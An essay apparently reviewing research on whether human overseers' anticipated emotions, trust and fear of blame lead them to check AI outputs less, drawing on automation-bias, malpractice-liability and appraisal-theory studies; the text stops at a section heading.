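# Anticipated Emotions, Over-reliance on AI, and When Overseers Stop Checking

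## The question, and what trust, reliance and checking mean

People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong outputs that they could have caught. This matters most for overseers, the people responsible for catching an AI system's mistakes before they do harm, such as an engineer who approves AI-written code. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes studies from the 1980s which found that users of computer decision aids followed clearly wrong advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The usual explanations for such lapses are attention, workload or the system's good record. A possible emotional explanation is that people stop checking because using the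 system feels good, or because they expect it to.

A reviewer at an insurance company approves claim reports drafted by an AI system. She reads the first fifty closely and checks their figures against the claim files. By the third week she skims each report and clicks approve. She may have learned that the reports are nearly always right, in which case some of the skimming is sensible. The queue may have grown, or her attention may have dulled, as it tends to in long monitoring jobs. Or she may have come to like the system and look forward to the free afternoon it gives her, and that pleasant expectation may have led her to check less. A colleague watching her couldn't tell which of these had happened, and people commonly call all of them "trusting the AI".

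### Attitude, act and search for evidence

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See deliberately called it an attitude, borrowing a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, which means acting on a system's output, is the behaviour at the end of that sequence. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, because time, effort, workload and a person's confidence in their own ability also affect it.

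So the reviewer can trust the system without relying on it, for instance when starting it up takes longer than writing a short report herself. She can also rely on it without trusting it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI invents things, reasons shallowly and is weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. It appealed to them for social reasons, since it was easy to reach and they could ask it things anonymously.

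Checking means looking for evidence, beyond the output itself, that the output is right. For the reviewer, this means opening the claim file. Rereading the report doesn't count, because a fluent wrong report can read exactly like a right one. Vigilance is sustained attention to possible errors over a period of monitoring. She could be vigilant all morning without opening a file, or open every tenth file because the rules require it while paying little attention.

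People can check less for reasons that have little to do with trust. Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make them scrutinize its reasoning less, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Checking also doesn't always prevent over-reliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on half of the questions and wrong on the rest. A browser extension logged the pages people opened, which allowed the experimenters to measure checking directly. Eighty-two people consulted non-AI sources on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Some people checked and still accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. When the chatbot was wrong, opening more non-AI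 pages did not predict a correct answer, perhaps because ordinary search results are misleading on these questions.

### Over-reliance and under-checking

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output when checking it, or using one's own judgement, would have done better. An overseer under-checks when she looks for less evidence than the risk warrants, even if the output happens to be right and nothing bad follows. For example, if 2% of reports are wrong, a reviewer who approves fifty without opening a file has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of passing no errors, in which case she will have noticed only that skimming is quick.

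How much checking do errors warrant? As a rough rule, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d the probability that the check reveals the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Say 10% of reports are wrong, opening the file reveals four errors in five, and a missed error costs ten hours of rework. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 hours, so a half-hour check pays. If only 2% of reports are wrong, the saving drops to 0.16 hours and the same check is a waste of time. The reviewer's skimming in week three could therefore be the right response to a good system. It becomes a lapse only if the error rate, or the harm an error can do, still justifies opening the file.

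### Three layers of trust

Researchers who study automation commonly divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is the general tendency to trust machines that the reviewer brought to the job. Learned trust comes from her experience with this system and from what she has heard about it. Situational trust is her trust in the system in a given situation, and it may differ between a routine claim on a quiet morning and a disputed one. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, draw on a framework by Hoff and Bashir that ties dispositional trust to characteristics of the person, such as age and culture, and situational trust to the task and its context.

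The division matters for the reviewer because a disposition is unlikely to change in three weeks. If trust explains the change in her behaviour, then either she learned something or the situation shifted. Some evidence points the same way. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students' general trust in AI, measured beforehand, did not correlate significantly with over-reliance, but their trust in the chatbot afterwards did (r = 0.441). Yazan and colleagues, however, found that people with more general trust in chatbots were less likely to open outside sources. Both positive results are hard to interpret because both studies measured that trust after the task. Someone who has accepted answers for half an hour without being told that any were wrong has a reason to report trust, whatever they felt at the start.

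### Counting over-reliance

Suppose the reviewer handles 100 reports, 10 of them wrong, and accepts 6 of those 10. Her over-reliance rate is 60%, because the rate is calculated only over the wrong reports. If she also accepts all 90 good reports, she agrees with the system 96% of the time and is right 94% of the time, and both figures look reassuring. A colleague who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time, only four points lower, with an over-reliance rate of 100%.

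Counting the wrong reports a reviewer accepts requires planted errors or a later audit to establish which reports were wrong. The count is also noisy when there are few errors. A reviewer who accepts 40% of wrong reports in the long run would accept six or more out of ten wrong ones about one time in six.

Counting this way follows what Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the traditional view. They reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and ten took this view. Another ten took an "appropriateness" view, in which people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. The reason for the extra step is that a person who accepts wrong advice may have held the same wrong opinion anyway. If the reviewer would have made the same mistake unaided in two of her six cases, and would have been right about the other eight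 wrong reports, then the system talked her out of a correct judgement in 4 cases of 8. (The remaining two studies took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.)

The appropriateness measure better separates people who were misled from people who were mistaken anyway. But it fits oversight poorly, because an overseer who opens a finished report usually has no earlier judgement of her own to compare it with. The traditional count suits her better, and it can fairly include the two mistakes she would have made alone if opening the file would have revealed them.

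### Why a questionnaire will not do

A rating of how far someone trusts the system gives one overall impression, whereas reliance consists of many separate decisions. Ratings are much easier to collect, but two reviewers can both answer "5 out of 7" while one accepts six wrong reports and the other accepts one. Raees and Papangelis note that people may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and may have to rely on a system they rate poorly. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether someone relies on AI appropriately.

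Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a gap between trust and reliance. They had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. These students rated the assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but followed its advice on the fifth question 61% of the time.

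That figure needs care because the fifth question was the one each student had been least sure about, and the assistant's advice on it was sometimes correct. A later experiment in the same paper removed both problems by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and having the assistant always argue against that answer. Among students who never saw the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 48%, compared with 38% for one that had been right on all four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet these students rated the consistently wrong assistant as more deceptive, so they had noticed something about it that didn't change their decisions.

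Trust and reliance are only loosely related across people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between trust in automation and dependence on it and found the average "quite low". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Even that figure should be treated with caution, because the study reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions. Trust still matters, as one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But an experiment that measures only trust has not measured reliance, let alone checking.

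### The argument in five premises

The claim that good feelings drive over-reliance on AI breaks down into five premises:

1. People feel good about using the system, or expect to feel good.
2. This raises their trust in it.
3. The added trust raises their reliance.
4. The reliance takes the form of checking less than the errors warrant.
5. What holds for vehicles holds for AI that produces text, code or advice.

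The last premise is a substantial assumption, needed because most of the relevant experiments concern automated vehicles. Even the measures of reliance may not carry over to generative AI. Raees and Papangelis note that existing measures come mostly from tasks in which a person accepts or rejects advice and there is a fixed right answer, whereas the output of generative AI often has none.

Premises 3 and 4 are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. A driver who trusts an automated car more may switch the automation on more often but watch the road as carefully as before, so reliance rises and checking doesn't change. An effect also weakens at each step of a chain like this. In a simple linear model where each step works only through the one before it, the standardised effects multiply. If feeling affects trust, trust affects reliance and reliance affects checking, each with a standardised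 effect of 0.4, the effect of feeling on checking is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, which is too small for most experiments to detect. Studies could therefore correctly find an effect at each step even if the effect of feeling on checking is negligible.

Emotion "drives" checking only if changing the emotion alone changes how much people check, with the system's accuracy, the workload, the stakes and what people know about the system all held fixed. A correlation between good feelings and less checking doesn't establish this, because an accurate system gives people a reason to feel good and a separate reason to check less. People may also grow fond of a system because they have stopped checking it and nothing has gone wrong. Experiments can confuse the two causes as well, since telling participants that a system is excellent may lift their mood but also gives them information about its reliability.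 If changing only the emotion altered checking while trust stayed the same, emotion would still be a cause of the lapse, but not by the route that premises 2 and 3 describe.

Yazan and colleagues came close to a test of this kind. Half of their participants used a chatbot whose neutral answers had been rewritten with friendly phrases and emojis, without changing the content. When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. It had no significant effect on whether they opened outside sources, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The researchers asked participants how warm the chatbot seemed but not how they felt, so the result is about friendly style and bears only indirectly on emotion. The browsing logs don't show that warmth makes people check less, but anyone who had recorded only agreement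 would probably have concluded that it does.

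## Anticipated emotions and feelings in the present

The first premise, that people feel good about using the system or expect to feel good, covers two kinds of emotion. The insurance reviewer may feel hopeful this morning that the AI's drafts will be right. She may also expect to be pleased on Friday if the queue is empty. She feels the hope now, but the pleasure is a prediction she could make even in a bad mood. In *Future-oriented emotions*, Baumgartner, Pieters and Bagozzi (2008) call the hope an anticipatory emotion and the expected pleasure an anticipated emotion. The names are easy to confuse, and research on automated vehicles does not always use "anticipated" in this sense.

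An anticipatory emotion is one a person feels now because of something that may happen. Hope and fear are the standard examples. An anticipated emotion is one a person expects to feel if an event happens, or fails to happen, such as joy or regret. Baumgartner and colleagues describe three differences between the two, but regard both as fuzzy categories with typical features and no strict test of membership.

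Uncertainty is part of an anticipatory emotion. The reviewer worries about a report because it may be wrong. Once she knows it is wrong, she may be annoyed, but she is no longer uncertain. People predict an anticipated emotion by assuming that the event has happened. When the reviewer asks herself how she would feel if she missed a forged invoice, she imagines having missed it and doesn't need to judge how likely that is.

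The two also differ in whether she feels anything. Worry is a real emotion and brings an urge to do something about its cause. An anticipated emotion is often only a forecast, so she can say calmly that she would be mortified. The distinction isn't sharp, because if she pictures the scene vividly enough she may start to feel mortified already. Finally, people can anticipate any emotion they can feel, including pride, guilt and relief, but only emotions about prospects can be anticipatory, which leaves hope, fear and close relatives such as optimism and nervousness.

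Feelings present during a judgement also differ in their source. An integral emotion is about the thing a person is judging, such as the reviewer's liking for the AI system. An incidental emotion has another source, such as a film she saw the night before. Her worry about a particular report is both anticipatory and integral. Her liking for the system is integral but not anticipatory, because it isn't about the future. Regret that she only predicts is neither integral nor incidental, because she doesn't feel it yet.

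Experimenters can use incidental emotion, which the system doesn't cause, to test whether mood affects checking. A cheerful film contains no information about the system's error rate, so if people check less after watching one, their mood is the likely cause. The effect of enjoying the system is harder to isolate, since people enjoy a system partly because it works well, which is also a reason to check it less.

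### Hard cases

"I feel confident it will be right" is most naturally read as describing an anticipatory emotion. Baumgartner and colleagues measured positive anticipatory emotion with two words, "confident" and "optimistic." But someone who believes that 98% of the reports are right might say the same thing and feel nothing. The remark also resembles what appraisal theorists call a certainty appraisal, the sense that one understands what is happening and can predict what comes next. Questionnaire answers about confidence alone will therefore mix a feeling with a belief, and the belief may be well founded.

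"I will be relieved when this is done" describes an anticipated emotion, since the speaker assumes the work will end and predicts how she will feel when it does. She would be relieved to finish even if several of the reports were wrong, and her expected relief gives her a reason to hurry. If she had said she would be relieved to hear that the auditors found no errors, she would have had a reason to check the reports.

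"I would feel stupid if I missed that" also expresses an anticipated emotion, and "stupid" was one of the words Baumgartner and colleagues used for negative anticipated emotions. The speaker imagines missing something and blames herself for it. She doesn't have to feel bad now or think she is likely to miss it.

Looking forward to a free afternoon is similar to a case Baumgartner and colleagues discuss, the joy of someone waiting for the first guests to arrive at their birthday party. German has a word for this feeling, *Vorfreude*, roughly "pre-joy". The person feels it in the present, as with an anticipatory emotion, but the party is not in doubt, so Baumgartner and colleagues don't count it as a clear example of one. Fear can also be an anticipated emotion, as when someone forecasts how frightened they would be if a doctor gave them a terminal diagnosis next week. Much of the pleasure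 people take in a labour-saving system is probably *Vorfreude*, because the time it saves is the least uncertain thing about it.

### The year-2000 study

In late 1999 many people worried that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail when "99" became "00". Baumgartner and colleagues used the occasion to compare the two kinds of emotion. They recruited 812 members of a panel representative of the Dutch population and randomly assigned 472 of them to answer questions both before and after the new year. The other 340 answered only the emotion questions, and only once. The researchers used their answers to test whether the questionnaire distinguished between the emotions.

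The first wave was in the first week of November 1999. Participants rated how worried, anxious, uncomfortable, optimistic and confident they were about how the date change would affect them personally. They then imagined that it was January and the change had caused problems. They said how relieved, satisfied, happy and proud they would feel if they had avoided or limited the harm through their own efforts, and how disappointed, annoyed, regretful, stupid, guilty and angry with themselves they would feel if they had done nothing. They also said whether they intended to take eight precautions, such as withdrawing extra cash and storing food. Two of the eight were themselves checks: having someone test their home electronics, and finding out whether their bank and insurers had prepared. In January the 472 participants reported what they had done.

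The table shows the standardised effect of each kind of emotion on intentions. A value of .27 means people one standard deviation higher on that emotion had intentions .27 standard deviations stronger, holding the rest of the model fixed. Intentions predicted reported behaviour with a standardised effect of .36. Multiplying each emotion's effect on intentions by .36 gives its effect on behaviour, shown in the last column.

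| Emotion | Effect on intentions | Implied effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hope (anticipatory) | −.01, not significant | about 0 |
| Worry (anticipatory) | .15 | .05 |
| Expected pride, relief and satisfaction (anticipated) | .12 | .04 |
| Expected regret, guilt and self-anger (anticipated) | .27 | .10 |

Expected regret and similar emotions had the largest effect of the four, but their effect on behaviour was still small. The model also included how likely people thought problems were and how anxious they were about the future in general, so the emotions predicted something those two did not. The model explained 38% of the variation in intentions and 13% of the variation in behaviour.

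People who thought problems more likely were much more worried (.54) and somewhat less hopeful (−.23), but they did not expect to feel more regret or more pride. This fits the definitions, since worry depends partly on how likely an event seems, while expected regret is about how one would feel if the event happened. It also suggests that as an AI system builds up a good record, its reviewer should worry less about each report but may still expect to feel just as stupid if she misses an error. The Dutch figures compare different people at one time, so they are only weak evidence of how one person's feelings would change over months.

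Hope neither increased nor reduced precautions once the model took account of worry. Baumgartner and colleagues had expected hope to encourage precautions, and they suggest that its effect depends on what people hope for. A sick person who hopes that someone will find a cure has little to do, while one who hopes to get better by eating well has a reason to change their diet. A reviewer who hopes that the drafts are right is like the first patient. Hopeful people tended to be less worried (hope and worry correlated at −.57), so they may have prepared less, but in the model, that would be due to their lower worry. If the same holds for overseers, feeling good about a system would matter mainly where it replaces concern.

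The study did not manipulate emotions, and participants reported their own behaviour. The comparison between the two kinds of emotion is also uneven. Clayton McClure, Riggs and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiating Anticipated and Anticipatory Emotions and Their Sensitivity to Depressive Symptoms*, point out that the Dutch questionnaire used different words for each kind, and that participants imagined a detailed sequence of events for anticipated emotions but only general "negative outcomes" for anticipatory ones. Another difference matters for oversight. The questions about anticipated emotion described the outcome as the result of what the participant had done or failed to do, while those about worry and hope did not. Expected regret may have predicted precautions so well because it was about the participants' own conduct, rather than because it was a forecast of how they would feel.

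Later studies used matching questions for anticipated and present feelings. Clayton McClure and colleagues gave 101 students short illustrated descriptions of everyday events, such as receiving money or losing a bag. They asked how each event would make the students feel if it happened and how imagining it made them feel now. The correlations between the two sets of ratings ranged from .45 to .51, so people who expect strong feelings tend to have some of them already, with many exceptions.

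Anderson and Clayton McClure (2026), in *Future-oriented emotions and physical activity*, asked 133 students about activities such as a yoga class. The pleasantness students expected predicted how much exercise they intended to do (β = .39), and the pleasantness they felt while imagining the activities predicted how likely they thought they were to do them (β = .52). Carrera and colleagues had found the same division in a 2012 study of binge drinking. It would make sense for an overseer too, since the regret she expects may lead her to resolve to open every fifth file, while how she feels at four o'clock affects whether she expects to open the next one. However, the two kinds of pleasantness correlated at .83 for physical activities, so their effects are hard to tell apart, and the question about intentions was much more general than the question about likelihood. Neither study recorded what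 participants later did.

Anderson and Clayton McClure also found, unexpectedly, that students who reported feeling better while imagining things unrelated to exercise, such as a concert in the park, intended to exercise more. The researchers tentatively suggest that these ratings reflected the students' general mood that day, which would be an incidental emotion.

### Emotions about the output and emotions about checking

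An overseer can anticipate feelings about the AI system's work or about her own, and these should affect her checking differently. If the reviewer expects to enjoy getting through the queue quickly, opening files spoils the pleasure, but if she expects to be proud of catching a forged invoice, she has to open files to catch one. Both are positive anticipated emotions, so an experimenter who added them together might find no effect on checking.

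| What the reviewer expects to feel | What the feeling is about | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure at finishing early | Using the system | Less |
| Pride at catching an error | Her own checking | More |
| Regret at missing an error | Her own checking | More |
| Embarrassment at querying a correct report | Her own checking | Less |
| Disappointment if the system turns out to be poor | The output | Unclear |

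The Dutch study did not test the first row, which is the version of the emotional explanation that people usually have in mind. The positive anticipated emotions in the study were pride and relief at having prevented harm, and these were associated with more precautions. The study therefore supports the second and third rows, though in a setting far from office work. Baumgartner and colleagues also suggest that positive emotions might have more influence when people are pursuing something good than when they are avoiding a threat, and a person who uses an AI system to save time is doing both.

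In the rule that a check is worth making when p × d × L > c, much of the loss L usually falls on someone else. The claimant waits for money or the company pays too much, and the reviewer may never hear of it. Her own feelings give her a second reason to check. Suppose she would work R extra hours to avoid the regret of having missed an error and P hours to have the pride of catching one, and that a missed error comes to light with probability q. Considering only her feelings and her time, she should check when

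p × d × (q × R + P) > c

Suppose 10% of reports are wrong, a check takes half an hour and reveals four errors in five, and she puts R at four hours and P at three. If she would find out about every error she missed, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 7 = 0.56 hours, which is more than the half hour a check takes, so she checks. If she would find out about only half of them, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.40 hours, and she doesn't check, even though the reports and the system are the same. Expected regret can therefore protect against over-reliance only where people find out about the errors they let through.

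People probably don't calculate like this. Baumgartner and colleagues contrast anticipated emotions with the values in expected-utility models because people who imagine an outcome tend to focus on how it would feel rather than how likely it is. So a reviewer who vividly imagines a disaster might keep checking long after p has become too small to justify it.

### Anticipated regret

Someone is disappointed when things turn out worse than they expected, and regrets a decision that they could have made differently. A reviewer who imagines a bad report getting through may think "the system let us down" or "I should have opened the file". Only the second thought is about something she could do today. Baumgartner and colleagues describe research by Gleicher and colleagues (1995) on thoughts of the form "if I had done X, Y would have happened", which psychologists call prefactuals. Gleicher and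 colleagues argue that prefactuals are especially motivating because they link the bad outcome to a specific action.

Most of the evidence on anticipated regret comes from health. In a 1995 study by Richard and colleagues, which Baumgartner and colleagues call influential, people who expected to feel worse after sex without a condom were more likely to expect to use one. Abraham and Sheeran (2004) found that anticipated regret predicted intentions to behave healily even after they allowed for other influences. These studies concern choices that people face occasionally and recognise as choices. The reviewer makes the same small decision fifty times a day, and by the third week she may make it without noticing or imagining the outcome, in which case anticipated regret can't influence her.

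People also tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel about future events, which is known as the impact bias. Clayton McClure and colleagues cite the suggestion that this exaggeration is useful because it makes outcomes seem important enough to act on. If so, experience could weaken this motivation. A reviewer who learns she missed an error and feels only slightly bad may expect less regret the next time.

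### Accountability

Blame comes from other people when they find out what happened, and managers can arrange for it more easily than for regret. Research on automation has mostly studied blame as accountability, meaning that a person expects to have to justify their decisions to someone.

This work grew out of research on automation bias, the use of automated cues instead of looking for information oneself. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, some with a monitoring aid that announced events and some without. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these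 six, and students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, proposed accountability as a remedy. Later researchers cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that people make fewer commission errors when they are accountable for accuracy. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer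 errors, whichever group they were in. Accountability may work once people feel accountable, but it could equally be that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that raised the stakes with money rather than accountability. People with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy reduced this over-reliance but did not eliminate it. People asked for advice less often, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI.

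Telling doctors that they were fully responsible did not, on its own, measurably improve their diagnoses. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave physicians ten written cases. The physicians diagnosed each case, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answer. Those who had read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a control group. With only 24 physicians in each group, a difference of nine points in either direction remains possible. Doctors also normally assume that they are responsible, so they may have learned nothing new from the statement. A third group, who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, were right 49.6% of the time. This was not significantly worse, but their confidence matched their accuracy much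 less well.

The group that did best, at 71.7%, received reminders of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. Liu and Wu suggest that a reminder at that point prompts verification, but they measured neither verification nor felt responsibility. Physicians in this group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the controls did, so the reminders did not simply make people resist the AI. The method would also be hard to use with the insurance reviewer, who usually has no earlier judgement for the draft to conflict with.

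None of these experiments measured emotion. Accountability may work because people expect to feel ashamed, but they may also respond to a deadline for explaining themselves, or to a clearer idea of what their employer wants.

### When blame favours following the AI

Fear of blame increases checking only if people expect more blame for accepting a wrong output than for rejecting a right one. Suppose the reviewer has looked at a report and thinks that it is wrong with probability w. If she approves it and it is wrong, she expects blame F (for following). If she rejects it and it was right, she expects blame V (for overriding). To keep her expected blame low, she should reject the report only when w × F > (1 − w) × V, or

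w > V / (F + V)

If she would get equal blame for the two mistakes, she rejects any report that is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose she gets little blame for approving a bad draft, because everyone approves the drafts, but a wrongly rejected claim brings a complaint against her. If V is three times F, she has to be more than 75% sure that a report is wrong before she rejects it. This also makes checking less useful. If the claim file could at best make her 60% sure that something is wrong, she would approve the report whatever she found, so she has no reason to open the file.

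The best evidence on whether blame really is this lopsided comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes research led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

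The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the verdict changed with the AI's opinion. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders an unnecessary scan, which costs money and causes anxiety but seldom looks like negligence. Rejecting a true alarm risks the worst verdict in the study. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives radiologists a strong reason to accept the AI's alarms. It gives them less reason to accept an all-clear, because jurors still blamed the radiologist half the time when the AI had missed the bleed too. Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced this to a third of the time.

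In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a non-standard one, either following or rejecting an AI system's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Among 1,202 US adults, the standard dose scored 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. The non-standard dose scored 5.16 and 4.74 respectively. Both doses therefore scored 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended them.

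The pattern was less regular in Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The 248 German physicians judged a doctor more harshly for giving a non-standard dose against the AI's advice than for following AI advice to give it. When the doctor gave the standard dose, the AI's advice did not significantly affect their judgments. Among German laypeople, the advice made a significant difference only for the standard dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported the US result five years earlier in a sample of 2,000, so it seems to be stable at least in the United States.

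In all these scenarios the patient has already been harmed, so they leave out the main benefit of overriding the AI, which is preventing harm when it is wrong. Real malpractice cases leave this out too, because a doctor who correctly overrides an AI will hardly ever appear in court, and may get no credit. Doctors presumably learn what to fear from malpractice cases.

Do doctors behave accordingly? In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. In three of the sessions, they also saw results that supposedly came from AI programs. The researchers had written these results and made 12 of them wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the results would not be saved.

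When the AI wrongly called a healthy scan abnormal, radiologists followed up 86.0% of the time if its result would be kept on file and 80.5% if it would not (p = .03). Without AI, they had followed up 51.4% of these scans. When the AI wrongly cleared a patient with cancer, radiologists missed the cancer in 33.0% of readings if the AI's result would be kept on file and 26.7% if it would not, compared with 2.7% when they had no AI. The roughly six-point difference between 33.0% and 26.7% was not significant, but it was based on four X-rays and five radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues infer that agreeing with the AI seemed the safe option when disagreement would be on record.

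This is the most direct evidence that blame can increase deference, and it comes from a pilot study with no real patients or lawsuits. The radiologists might also have deferred more to saved results because they seemed more official. Most of the deference remained when the radiologists believed nobody would see the AI's results, so fear of a record explains only a small part of it. The fear may be stronger in practice. The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images.

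Jurors do give credit for checking if they hear about it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists face pressure to go along with the AI, since "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A second reading makes disagreeing less risky, so a radiologist who fears blame has a reason to do one. But the jurors knew only that the radiologist had read the scan twice, not how carefully, so the insurance reviewer could protect herself in the same way by opening every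 claim file for ten seconds before she clicks approve.

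## How appraisal theory links emotion to careful scrutiny

Expected regret and fear of blame give an overseer reasons to check or not to check. An emotion might also influence her without giving her a reason, by changing how closely she examines what is in front of her. The psychologists who have developed this idea furthest start from appraisal theory, which tries to explain why people feel one emotion rather than another. It holds that events cause emotions indirectly. People first evaluate, or appraise, what an event means for them, usually fast and without deliberate thought, and the emotion depends on that appraisal.

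In 1985 Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked 16 students to recall times when they had felt each of 15 emotions, and to rate what the situations had been like. Six dimensions distinguished the emotions: how pleasant the situation was, how certain the person felt about it, how much effort it demanded, how much attention they wanted to give it, whether they or someone else was responsible, and whether it was beyond anyone's control. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but angry people tend to be sure what happened and to hold someone else responsible, whereas frightened people don't know what will happen next.

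Other theorists divide up the appraisals differently. Richard Lazarus put most weight on goals. He proposed that people evaluate whether an event matters to their goals, whether it helps or harms, and whether they can cope with it. In his theory, an event that is irrelevant to a person's goals produces no emotion. Ira Roseman worked out which combinations of appraisals should produce which emotions. Klaus Scherer proposed that people make the appraisals in a fixed order, beginning with whether the event is new and relevant.

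The appraisal that matters most for scrutiny is certainty, the sense of knowing what is happening and what will happen next. *Angry (or Disgusted), but Adjusting?* (Inbar and Gilovich, 2011) classifies anger, disgust and happiness as high in certainty, and fear, sadness and hope as low.

### One error, three emotions

Suppose an AI system drafts a claim report that puts the damage at $4,000 when the claim file lists $40,000, and three reviewers notice the mistake. The first knows that the supplier rushed out an update that sometimes drops a zero, and she is angry. The second doesn't know why it happened or how many reports are affected, and she is worried. The third feels little, because she knows that the payments team re-enters every amount from the claim file, so the mistake can't affect a claimant.

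| Appraisal | Angry reviewer | Worried reviewer | Indifferent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter to her goals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it pleasant? | No | No | Neither |
| Does she understand it? | Yes, the update drops zeros | No | Well enough |
| Who is responsible? | The supplier | She can't tell | She doesn't ask |
| Can anyone control it? | Yes, the supplier can fix it | Perhaps not | She doesn't ask |

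The angry reviewer thinks she knows what went wrong, so she will probably look for missing zeros and little else, even if the system makes other mistakes. The worried reviewer doesn't know what to look for, which gives her a reason to read the whole file. But their beliefs alone could explain this difference. A calm person who had heard about the update would also look for missing zeros. Experimenters therefore mostly use incidental emotions, which are caused by something unrelated to the task.

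### Appraisals that outlast their cause

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that an emotion inclines people to appraise the next situation as they appraised the one that caused the emotion, even if the two are unrelated. They called this an appraisal tendency. Someone who is still angry about a row at breakfast should tend to see events at work as predictable and controllable, while someone who is still frightened should tend to see them as uncertain. In 2001 they found that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and angry people were optimistic. A theory based only on whether a feeling is pleasant would have predicted pessimism in both groups.

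A large replication supported part of this. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. The results fitted the theory for optimism about risks in general, about positive events and about ambiguous events, but not for optimism about negative events or for preferences between risky and safe options. Lu and colleagues also added hope, which is pleasant but low in certainty and control, and the theory's predictions for it failed. The replication measured how fearful, angry, happy or hopeful people generally are, and how they judge risks. It did not test whether a passing emotion changes how carefully people examine evidence.

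### Why certainty would cut an examination short

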